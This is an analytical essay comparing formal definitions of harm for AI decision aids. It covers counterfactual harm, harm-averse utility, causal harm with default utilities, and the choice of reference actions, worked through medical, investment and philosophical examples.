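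Expected harm and expected benefit each depend on the joint distribution, but their difference does not. If the allergy occurred only in patients who are not robust, benefit minus harm for treatment 2 would also be 0.3 − 0. Treating harm and benefit differently therefore requires the causal model, or other assumptions that determine each quantity.

### Giving harm extra weight

Because expected utility depends only on the difference, an agent that maximises it will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting a penalty. Their harm-penalised utility is

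V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y),

where the number λ is the agent's harm aversion. By Theorem 1, its expected value is

E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ)E[h | a, x].

A unit of harm therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. If λ is zero, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If λ is positive, the agent is harm averse and will accept lower expected utility if that avoids enough harm. A negative λ would make the agent seek harm.

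The expected value of V is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2. Any positive λ therefore breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1, the treatment that Richens and colleagues say doctors choose.

A larger weight can lead to more deaths. In the variant where only 18% of patients are allergic, two more patients in every hundred survive with treatment 2 than with treatment 1, but an agent with λ above 2/9 (about 0.22) still recommends treatment 1.

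Suppose instead that treatment 1 is unavailable and treatment 2 is in its original form. Leaving patients untreated has an expected value of 0.5, with no deduction for harm because it is the reference. An agent with λ above 3 therefore withholds the drug, and half of the patients die instead of a fifth. The threshold is 3 because treatment 2 saves four patients for every one it kills, which is exactly the ratio an agent with λ = 3 requires.

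The definition does not determine λ, so whoever builds the decision aid has to decide how many rescues should justify one death. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ, the agent never picks an action when another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They also prove that objectives that depend only on context, action and realised outcome lack this guarantee if the outcome probabilities can change. Critics dispute whether such harm-averse preferences are coherent.

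### An investment assistant

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Risk aversion gives no reason to prefer either of the two treatments, because recovery and death are equally likely under both. Richens and colleagues use an investment example to compare the two attitudes when the risks differ.

Alice invests $80 and expects a return that follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The return includes her original money and can be negative, in which case she owes money. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it can do one of the following:

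- multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K;
- make a clever trade that adds exactly $10 to the return, whatever that turns out to be;
- cancel the investment and give her back her $80.

The reference is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as K = 1.

An agent that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20, which returns $2,000 on average. If Alice would have lost $100 on the original investment, she loses $2,000 instead.

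A variance-averse agent maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance, a standard approach in portfolio theory. For the multiplied investment, this is 100K − 10,000K²λ, which is highest at K = 1/(200λ), up to the limit of 20. The trade scores 110 − 10,000λ, and cancelling scores 80 for any λ.

| Weight on variance (λ) | Best K, and its score | Score of the trade | Score of cancelling | Choice |
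|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5, scoring 250 | 100 | 80 | multiply |
| 0.002 | 2.5, scoring 125 | 90 | 80 | multiply |
| 0.003 | 1.67, scoring 83.3 | 80 | 80 | multiply |
| 0.004 | 1.25, scoring 62.5 | 70 | 80 | cancel |

The agent always prefers the trade to leaving the investment alone, because the trade adds $10 and leaves the variance unchanged. But another option always scores higher. When the weight on variance is low, multiplying the investment adds far more than $10. When the weight is high, the market's fluctuations make any investment score below the guaranteed $80 from cancelling. The agent switches from multiplying to cancelling at λ = 0.003125, where both score 80 and the trade scores 78.75.

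Richens and colleagues also describe this agent as willing to reduce the investment, but according to their formulas, K never falls below 1.6 before the agent cancels.

The result also depends on the size of the gain. If the trade added more than $11.25, the variance-averse agent would choose it for some range of weights. The example therefore shows that such an agent can pass up a guaranteed gain, but not that it always will. It can do so because it penalises the trade for the market's fluctuations, even though Alice would have faced the same fluctuations anyway.

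A harm-averse agent maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. The trade does no harm, because however the market moves, it leaves Alice $10 better off than she would have been. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because the investment would often have returned more than $80. It also has a lower expected return than the trade, so this agent never cancels. Multiplying the investment by K > 1 harms Alice only when the return is negative. The expected harm is about $8.33 for each unit of K above 1, or $158 at K = 20. The agent chooses K = 20 if λ is below about 11.9, and the trade if λ is higher.

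That threshold is surprisingly high. An agent that gives harm twelve times the weight of benefit (λ = 11) still multiplies the investment by 20. Alice then has about a one-in-six chance of a loss, and when she does lose, she loses over $1,000 on average. Expected return and expected harm both rise in proportion to K, so the agent chooses one extreme or the other. Harm aversion does not replace caution about risk, so if a loss of $2,000 would be more than twenty times as bad for Alice as a loss of $100, her utility function has to reflect that.

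The trade counts as harmless because of the model's assumption that the market would have moved the same way without it. If the return under the reference were instead drawn independently from the same distribution, the trade's expected harm would be about $52, even though the separate distributions of returns would be unchanged. Assuming the same market movement is reasonable for a small investor. What the original investment would have returned can also be checked afterwards, unlike what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

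### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues derive a general formula for expected harm in models like this one, where a single normally distributed input drives the outcome under every action. Suppose that, compared with the reference, an action raises the mean outcome by m and changes the standard deviation by s. With z = m/|s|, the expected harm is

|s| × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. For K = 20 in the investment example, both m and s are 1,900, so z is 1 and the expected harm is about $158. For the trade, s is zero and the mean rises, so there is no harm.

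Richens and colleagues apply the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. An earlier meta-analysis by Crippa and Orsini combined randomised trials into a curve relating daily dose to improvement in symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard psychiatric scale. Richens and colleagues set utility equal to this improvement and use a dose of zero as the reference. The average improvement rises with the dose to a peak at 19.3 mg a day, and responses vary more as the dose increases.

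An agent that ignores harm therefore chooses 19.3 mg, while one with λ = 100 chooses 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that a dose below the peak can reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by only 2%. Their published parameters imply that this dose is about 16.3 mg, lower than the one chosen at λ = 100, and give the following absolute figures.

| Daily dose | Expected improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) |
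|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0053 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

The percentages make the lower dose look better than it is. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg to 16.3 mg gives up about 0.2 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above roughly 43. Richens and colleagues justify a large weight on the grounds that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. But at 19.3 mg the model already implies a ratio of nearly 2,000 to 1, and only about one patient in 230 would do worse on that dose than on none.

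These figures come from a calculation with a fitted model, and Richens and colleagues did not test the method on patients. The calculation treats the variation in the curve as differences between patients, whereas random effects in a meta-analysis usually describe differences between trials. For simplicity, it also treats the curve's two coefficients as independent. It assumes that the remaining noise in a patient's outcome would be the same at every dose.

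Utility depends only on the symptom score, so "harm" here means a worse score than the patient would have had without the drug, and side effects do not count. Doctors who lower a dose are often worried about side effects, and including these in the utility could change the best dose even for an agent that gives harm no extra weight.

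## Harm as causing an outcome below a default utility

Counterfactual harm is zero whenever something equally bad would have happened under the reference. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so by the counterfactual formula Alice has not harmed him, though most people would say that she has. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption.

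Automated systems can create the same puzzle. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs what might be a rebel camp. The camp turns out to hold refugees, whom rebels from a neighbouring camp were about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the drone didn't harm them. Beckers and colleagues therefore ask whether an action caused a bad outcome, which requires exact definitions of "caused" and "bad".

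### Causing what would have happened anyway

On the simplest test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Alice's theft fails this test. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive one, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed and Halpern later modified. An action, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of one outcome rather than another if

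- the action and the outcome both happened;
- switching to the alternative, while holding some of the other variables (or none) at the values they actually had, produces the other outcome;
- no smaller part of the action would pass the test by itself.

The last condition removes irrelevant details. If Alice whistled while she robbed Bob, the cause is the robbery, not the robbery plus the whistling.

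Richens and colleagues give equations for the robbery in which A = 1 if Alice robs Bob, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if Bob still has his clubs.

- E = 1 − A, because Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice does not.
- B = 1 if A and E are both 0, otherwise 0.

In the actual case, A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. If we change A to 0 and let the other variables respond, E becomes 1 and Bob still loses his clubs. But if we change A to 0 and hold E at its actual value of 0, Bob keeps them. Alice's theft is therefore an actual cause of his loss. We hold E fixed because Eve never robbed him, so she can't be the reason his clubs are missing.

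The result can depend on which variables the model contains. In an example from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. If the model includes only the heart attack, the cannonball's impact and the death, the heart attack is not a cause of death, because without it the impact would have killed him. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball kills him. If we hold that variable at its actual value, "no", and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack counts as a cause. They accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that they can do so only once someone has written down the causal structure.

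### The conditions for harm

The definition adapts a proposal by the philosopher Bontly, who compared the state an event caused with a contrasting state in which the person is better off. Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility and add a default utility d. If the actual outcome is o, the action harms the user when

- U(o) < d, so the outcome is below the default;
- for some alternative action and some outcome o′ with U(o′) > U(o), the action rather than the alternative caused o rather than o′.

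The harm is strict if also U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome that the alternative would have produced with nothing held fixed.

Suppose keeping the clubs has a utility of 1 for Bob, losing them has a utility of 0, and the default is 1. Bob's outcome is below the default, and Alice's theft caused him to lose the clubs rather than keep them. The harm is also strict, because he would have been equally badly off without her theft and the last condition allows ties.

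Each of the main conditions rules out some cases. Suppose the default for a patient is full health, but the best available operation offers only temporary relief. After a successful operation she is still below the default, but the operation has not harmed her because no alternative would have given her a better outcome.

The condition for strict harm matters when an action prevents something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, less severely than hitting the car would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car. Suppose the default is 1 and the only alternative was to do nothing. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that the autonomous car did not hit the stationary one, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him.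 But doing nothing would actually have led to a utility of 0, so the harm is not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

Bob replies that the system should have alerted him, because he could have steered to safety. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about what the car could have done, but it doesn't settle the argument.

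Richens and colleagues claim that strict harm is essentially their definition with a utility threshold added and the worst case taken over all possible reference actions. The robbery is a counterexample, because Alice's theft is strict harm but their basic formula gives zero for it under either reference action. When the outcome's utility is below the default, the two approaches agree for any alternative that would have changed the user's utility.

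### How much harm

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure the harm relative to one alternative as

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

and take the largest value over all alternatives for which the causal condition holds. The user's loss is thus the gap between what she got and the best she could have had, but anything above the default does not count.

In their example, a restaurant bill is $100 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. A 20% tip is customary, so the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip, leaving all of it causes no harm, while leaving $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, the same $5 tip causes a harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A tip of $20 or more causes no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30.

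Minimising harm is different from maximising utility. Beckers and colleagues allow separate thresholds for harm and benefit, so a tip within the normal range is neither a harm nor a benefit. Richens and colleagues treat benefit as the exact opposite of harm.

When the facts are uncertain, the obvious extension is to average the harm over the possible cases. Suppose a patient can take medication that keeps her stable (utility 0.5) or have surgery with a 90% chance of curing her (utility 1) and a 10% chance of killing her (utility 0). The expected harm of each option depends on the default utility.

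| Default utility | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.45 | 0.05 | surgery |
| 0.5 (her present state) | 0 | 0.05 | medication |

These figures follow from the formula, but for the first row Beckers and colleagues give values equivalent to 0.5 and 0.1, which measure the shortfall from full health regardless of what the other option would have achieved. The ranking is the same. Beckers and colleagues argue that the lower default suits a patient who has grown used to her medication, because it reflects the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough result is guaranteed. But with that default, an aid that only minimised expected harm would advise against surgery even if the risk of death were one in a million.

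### Small risks and many people

Beckers and colleagues can discount such risks by replacing each probability with a weight, which can be larger or smaller than the probability. Their example is a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that risk. A safe trip has a utility of 1 at full speed and 0.9 at the lower speed, and death has a utility of −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at full speed and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer the faster car. If the weight on a probability of one in two million is zero, the harm at full speed falls to zero and the calculation matches their preference.

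The same device addresses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People seem to judge one premature death worse than five million headaches, the headaches worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, and those risks worse than the one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that the risks come from two different stories. In one, people drive to a pharmacy and ignore the familiar danger. In the other, poisonous gas threatens a city and people exaggerate the danger.

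This is plausible as psychology, but about five people die on average in each story. An aid that copied the weights would count those deaths as zero in the first story and as more than five in the second. Beckers and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and more people died as a result. They leave policymakers to decide how far to follow such attitudes.

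Applying the weights to each possible case separately also creates a technical difficulty. If a modeller divides a case with a probability of one in a thousand into a thousand equally likely variants, each has a probability of one in a million, so a rule that gives no weight to one-in-a-million events would exclude all of them.

When a decision affects many people, the starting point is to add up the harm to each person. Suppose a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody. The second conclusion holds only if the patients' default utility is as low as that of dying from their disease. If the default were survival, as in the example of the two treatments, sparing Billy would harm five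 people, because the transplants would have saved them. The choice of default therefore has to assume the moral conclusion that the patients have no claim on Billy's organs.

A simple sum of harms also doesn't reflect how harm is distributed across groups. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit each, the total is the same whether they are a random sample or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that need protection. They add a fixed penalty to the total if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that avoids it ranks above every policy that incurs it. If every policy incurs it, the ranking depends only on total harm.

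Computing harm this way can be slow, because the causal test may require searching every combination of variables to hold fixed. In the worst case, the time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect useful models to be small. Richens and colleagues respond that even their simple dosing model has continuous doses and outcomes, so an exhaustive search is impossible.

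### Counting only some of the causal paths

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption without a default utility. In the general version of their definition, the modeller chooses which causal paths from the action to the outcome count. Variables off those paths keep their actual values, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The harm Alice did directly is calculated by excluding the path from her theft to Eve's behaviour. Eve then stays inactive in the comparison, so Bob keeps his clubs and the direct harm is 1. The total harm, which includes every path, is still zero.

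Richens and colleagues conclude that direct and total harm are different quantities, and that anyone who asks about harm has to specify which one they mean. They compare two cases. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, who has $2, before a more effective thief can take both dollars. In the other, Alice shoots a captive painlessly because she cannot otherwise stop his captor from torturing him to death. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the best, middle and worst outcomes, the equations are identical for both cases, giving a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. Yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and, Richens and colleagues suggest, that Alice did not harm the captive.

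Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers already choose paths when they study treatments. For example, if the untreated patients in a trial receive extra nursing, a researcher studying the effect of the drug itself should exclude the effect of the nursing, while one comparing the two packages of care should include it. This is a good defence when the question is clear beforehand. In the cases of the thief and the captive, though, the modeller can only choose the right path by working back from the verdict people already want.

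The definition of Beckers and colleagues has a similar problem. If the default is the best outcome, both the thief and the shooter cause harm, though not strict harm. To count the thief's act as harm but not the shooter's, one has to give the captive a lower default.

### A hopeless rescue and a repaid theft

Richens and colleagues also argue that the causal definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy marksmen watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second marksman kills the soldier.

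No choice by the officer could have saved the soldier. But if the officer had attempted a rescue, and we hold fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire, then the second marksman doesn't fire either and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction therefore counts as a cause of the death. The default utility has to be higher than the utility of death, because otherwise the marksman who fired would not have harmed the soldier. So the officer harmed him too. The harm is even strict, since a rescue attempt would actually have ended just as badly.

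In the 2024 journal version of their first paper, Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler case. An officer commands two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who always does the opposite of what he is told, so one of them will shoot the victim whatever the order. It seems right to say that the officer caused the death if he orders them to shoot, but much less plausible if he gives no such order, though the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues suggest that one could appeal to the moral difference between giving the order and not giving it, but they set the problem aside because it affects theories of causation in general. This is a fair account of the problem's source, but their definition of harm still gives the same result for the drowning soldier.

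In another counterexample, the causal definition does not count a theft as harm. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and takes K dollars, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him K dollars. Bob ends up with $1, so if the default is $1, he has not been harmed. For the theft to count as a harm of K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, so the amount Bob is entitled to would grow with the amount stolen. The direct harm is K, because it excludes effects that pass through the colleague's gift.

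A defender of the causal definition could measure Bob's wealth before the colleague repays him. Bob has 1 − K dollars at that point, so with a default of $1 the harm is K. Beckers and colleagues already allow variables that refer to particular times. But someone has to choose the time, which was also the difficulty with the taxi passenger whose broken leg saved him from the plane crash.

| Case | Total harm | Direct harm | Causal definition |
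|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | strict harm |
| Thief takes $1 before another takes $2 | 0 | 1 | harm, not strict |
| Officer does not attempt the rescue | 0 | 1, if the first marksman's behaviour stays fixed | strict harm |
| Colleague repays the stolen money | 0 | K | no harm, with a default of $1 |

Some of these verdicts rest on more than intuition. The repaid theft still has to count as a loss, because otherwise nobody could say what Alice owes or how much the colleague gave up. Clearing the officer also has a practical basis, since advising him to attempt the rescue would have saved nobody. But the same reasoning would clear Alice, since advising her not to steal would not have saved Bob's clubs either. The difference is that Alice did something she had no right to do, a moral judgement that the equations leave out. Nobody acted wrongly in the case of Batman's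 heart attack, and nobody could have changed anything at stake, so the claim that it harmed him seems to rest on intuition alone.

Pre-emption also determines how Beckers and colleagues rank the two treatments in the shared example. Treatment 2 ranks worse, at 20% against 16%, only because they include the 4% of patients who would have died under every option. Those patients count only if the model has a variable for whether the drug or the disease killed them, and the three short equations for the example have no such variable. A doctor who prefers treatment 1 for this reason avoids causing some deaths but does not prevent any.

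### Causing someone to be worse off than before

A definition of harm can keep the causal condition without choosing a default utility by comparing the user with her own past. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends the view that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before in some respect, though not necessarily overall. He relies on common-sense judgements about causation instead of a particular theory.

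The strongest point in its favour is that the baseline is a matter of fact, so nobody has to decide what level of utility Bob was entitled to. Bob had his clubs, Alice's theft caused him to lose them, and Eve's plans make no difference. In the treatment example, the common-sense view is that the disease causes the deaths after treatment 1 and the drug causes the deaths after treatment 2. On that reading, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 20% of patients.

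Like the simpler before-and-after test, this account has trouble with missed gains, such as the million dollars that the kidnapped model would have won. Since the account covers harm in any respect, a defender can say that the kidnappers harmed her by taking away her freedom, but that harm has nothing to do with the million dollars.

### Giving up the word

Bradley responds to such difficulties by abandoning the notion of harm. According to Beckers and colleagues, he thinks that the counterfactual account faces apparently fatal counterexamples and that no alternative has won much support. He regards two problems as very serious: pre-emption, and the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them. Carlson and colleagues disagree with Klocksiem about the second.

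The best evidence for Bradley's view may be the cases of the thief and the merciful shooter. The two cases have the same equations and utilities, yet people judge them differently. No definition that uses only equations and utilities can agree with both judgements, and each repair adds something the modeller has to choose, such as a default or a set of paths. Bradley could say that these choices show people using the word "harm" for several different things.

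Beckers and colleagues reply that many of the counterexamples are really about causation, and that formal models of causation have made progress on the same puzzles. They see the adjustable default as an advantage because it makes explicit what people disagree about. They also point out that regulators already use the word "harm", so refusing to define it would leave its meaning to whoever applies the rules.

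That is a good reason to define "harm" in a regulation, but a designer can still follow Bradley's advice when reporting what a system does. For treatment 2, a report could state how many patients the drug kills, how many of those would have lived without treatment, and how many would have died under every option. Calling the drug harmful or harmless would tell a reader who knew those figures nothing more about it.

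## How the choice of reference changes the verdict

How many of the patients killed by treatment 2 "would have lived" depends on what they would have received instead. In the shared example, we can vary this reference while keeping the drug and the patients the same. The expected counterfactual harm is then the share of patients who die under treatment 2 but would have recovered under the reference. One patient in five is allergic to treatment 2 and dies from it. If the hidden traits are independent, allergic patients would recover at the same rate as anyone else on no treatment or on treatment 1, so the harm relative to either reference is 0.2 times the recovery rate under that reference.

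Richens and colleagues report the harm of 0.10 in the first row below. The rest of the table is new arithmetic using their equations.

| Reference | Harm of treatment 2 | Benefit of treatment 2 | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No treatment or treatment 1, decided by a coin toss | (0.10 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.13 | (0.40 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.28 | 0.15 |

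A better alternative would have saved more of the allergic patients, so the same drug harms more people when compared with it. Compared with treatment 1, 16 patients in a hundred do worse on the drug and 16 do better. These figures assume that the traits are independent. If the same patients died under both treatments, the drug would harm nobody, and if no patient died under both, it would harm 20 in a hundred.

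### Two ways to read a reference distribution

In the last row, the reference is a distribution over two actions. Richens and colleagues point out that their definition extends easily to such cases. One keeps the patient and her hidden traits fixed, draws the reference action at random, and averages the harm over the draws.

The measured harm can depend on which patients receive each action under the reference policy, as well as on how many do. Suppose current practice leaves half of patients untreated and gives treatment 1 to the other half, but doctors choose who gets what. If they can recognise the robust patients and leave exactly those untreated, 80% of patients recover under current practice, and the harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If they treat only the robust patients, 50% recover and the harm is 0.10. If they choose by coin toss, the harm is 0.13. A reference policy therefore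 has to specify which patients receive each action, and if doctors respond to unrecorded features of patients, the records won't show how they made that choice.

A reference distribution can also mean a spread of outcomes. One then compares the patient's outcome with an outcome drawn at random from some population, such as untreated patients, independently of her own traits. The harm of treatment 1 is the chance that she dies (0.2) times the chance that a randomly chosen untreated patient recovers (0.5), which is 0.10 even though treatment 1 causes no deaths.

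Treatment 2 also has a harm of 0.10 on this reading, so the two drugs are tied again. Doing nothing has a harm of 0.25 even when compared with itself, because an untreated patient dies with probability 0.5 and another untreated patient recovers with probability 0.5.

The two readings agree when a person's outcome under one action is independent of her outcome under the other. Richens and colleagues call this counterfactual independence and say that their measure then reduces to the ordinary comparison of risks in a clinical trial. The assumption holds for treatment 2, because allergy is independent of robustness, but not for treatment 1, because only patients who are not robust die under it.

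The random draw is practical because it requires only the separate outcome distributions for treated and untreated patients, which a trial can measure. It measures how often a treated patient does worse than a randomly chosen untreated one. If a judge refuses a defendant bail on an aid's advice, the defendant may want to know how others with similar records fared. If he did worse than they did, that is evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show that the advice left him worse off than he would have been without it.

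### Better at every level, worse for some people

Even when one distribution is clearly better than another, comparing them doesn't establish whether each person is better off. One distribution stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome level, at least as large a share of people reach or exceed it, and the share is larger for at least one level. Anyone who prefers higher outcomes then gets at least as much expected utility from the dominant distribution, however they value the steps between levels.

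Suppose three patients would have health scores of 1, 2 and 3 without treatment, and 4, 3 and 2 with it, listed in the same order. Treatment raises the worst score from 1 to 2, the middle score from 2 to 3, and the best from 3 to 4, but the third patient's score falls from 3 to 2. The two distributions don't show this loss because they give only the number of patients with each score, and the treatment reverses the patients' ranking.

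Dominance guarantees that treated outcomes can be matched to untreated ones so that nobody loses, by pairing the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. But this matching may not pair each patient's treated outcome with the same patient's untreated outcome. In the shared example, both treatments dominate no treatment, with 80% recovery against 50%. Treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than without treatment, but treatment 2 leaves 10% of patients worse off.

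Without dominance, every matching of treated to untreated outcomes leaves some patients worse off under treatment. In the tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud, five in six untreated patients still have latent tuberculosis after a year, while half of those on strong antibiotics have an extensively resistant form, which is worse. Under any matching, at least a third of patients (5/6 + 1/2 − 1) do worse on the antibiotics than they would have untreated.

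Dominance is about as good an argument as a health service could have for choosing a policy for strangers, but it gives the third patient no reason to think the treatment was good for her.

### Harming and failing to benefit

Most disputes about references concern a single alternative action. In the standard puzzle, which philosophers call the omission problem, Alice keeps golf clubs that Bob would have liked. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the reference because Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so keeping them causes zero harm.

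They then make Alice a clerk in a golf shop where Bob has already paid for the clubs. The reference is now that she hands them over, so the harm of keeping them is 1. The utilities are the same as before, and so is the causal equation (Bob has clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him).

Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a professional golfer who has bought his caddy a new set of clubs every season and one year doesn't. They also compare a waiter in the United States, who earns much of his income from tips, with one in a European country where nobody expects to tip. A customer who leaves no tip harms the first waiter but not the second. Their definition captures this difference with a default utility, whereas Richens and colleagues would use a default action.

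Neither definition explains why failing to benefit someone differs from harming them, though each can represent the difference once somebody has decided what Bob could expect. It would be circular to decide this by asking whether Alice would harm him by keeping the clubs, so the expectation has to come from something else, such as a contract or a professional duty. Custom is less reliable. If most employers in a town cheat their workers, a worker who loses part of his pay is no worse off than custom would have left him, but few people would say his employer did him no harm.

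Reference actions have one advantage over a single default utility. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve plans to rob Bob but will not dare to if he is holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility when he is robbed. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, because Eve would not have robbed Bob if Alice had given him a club. With reference actions, each person can have her own. Eve's is to leave Bob alone and Alice's is to keep her clubs, so only Eve harms Bob.

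A decision aid that fails to mention a better treatment raises the same question. The patient misses the same benefit whatever the aid was meant to do. If the aid is a free website that lists common remedies, it resembles the friend with the golf clubs. If a hospital pays for it to find the best treatment for each patient, it resembles the shop clerk.

### Five clinical cases

Richens and colleagues also choose references for several medical cases involving the two treatments. In four of them, a patient dies and the question is whether the doctor's or passer-by's action harmed her.

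| What happened before the death | Reference | Chance she would have lived under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | no treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, although guidelines required treatment 1 | treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2, and the patient had an allergic reaction | no treatment | 0.5 |
| A passer-by with no duty of care gave nothing | no treatment | 0 |

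Richens and colleagues state only which harms are zero, and the values 0.6 and 0.5 follow from their equations. The 0.6 arises because a patient who dies untreated cannot be robust, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of such patients. In their fifth case, the trial in which untreated patients receive extra nursing, the reference is a placebo.

The doctor who gave nothing and the passer-by did the same thing, with the same result, but they get different harm scores because only the doctor had a duty to treat. Richens and colleagues add that the passer-by's failure to help may still be reprehensible, even though his harm score is zero.

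The third case is the most disputed. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them can never harm anyone, even when a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than her illness would have. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable action, and that any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. Here they use no treatment as the reference, because the question is what the drug did to the patient, not whether the doctor did her job.

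The reply is sound, but it means that the two questions need different references. The doctor did no worse than the guidelines required, but there is an even chance that the drug killed this patient, who would have lived without treatment. A hospital investigating the death needs both answers, and it would be wrong to treat the first as evidence that the drug is safe.

### The case for each candidate

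Doing nothing is the usual reference for drugs, because researchers describe a drug's risks by comparing treated patients with a control group. It is also easy to build into a machine. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models an AI agent that scores the possible responses to each request by the harm they would cause and picks the one with the lowest score. Refusal is always an option, so the agent's choice never scores worse than refusing. This guarantee covers only the agent's own weighted total of four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit). The agent can still choose an action that is worse than refusal on one of the four, and the community may weigh them differently.

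In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues object that if the reference is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2, contrary to medical practice. Their conclusion holds for an aid that only minimises harm, but the aid that Richens and colleagues propose also counts benefits, so it withholds treatment 2 only if its harm aversion is above 3.

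Standard care is a more natural reference once an established treatment exists, since that is what the patient would otherwise receive. Richens and colleagues consider it the natural choice for judging negligence. But it favours whichever treatment came first. Treatment 2 harms 16% of patients if treatment 1 is the standard, and the same calculation gives 16% for treatment 1 if treatment 2 is the standard. An aid with any degree of harm aversion therefore recommends the treatment doctors already use, so identical patients would get different recommendations in hospitals with different standards. Changing the standard each time a new drug passes the test can also bring back a drug that was replaced earlier.

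One could avoid this by comparing each action with the best alternative for the individual patient, as Beckers and colleagues do. Richens and colleagues accept that this may be the right measure for a doctor who can observe the patient's hidden traits. Without that knowledge, nobody can meet the standard. In the shared example, choosing the best action for each patient would save 96% of them, since only those who are not robust, are resistant and are allergic die whatever happens. Treatments 1 and 2 each save 80%, so with this reference the counterfactual harm is 0.16 for each treatment and 0.46 for no treatment. Richens and colleagues object that when another treatment would have worked better for some patients, doctors usually call the one given less effective rather than harmful.

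The best alternative also depends on what counts as an option. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river by the arm, breaking it. The rescue did not harm Betty if the only alternative was to let her drown, but it may have if Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking the arm. People can reasonably disagree about whether Veronica could have done so.

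Another possible reference is what the agent would otherwise have done, but this gives bad agents too much credit. In another case that Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Compared with that alternative, the Joker has benefited Batman. A company could similarly defend a poor decision aid by pointing out that it would otherwise have released a worse one.

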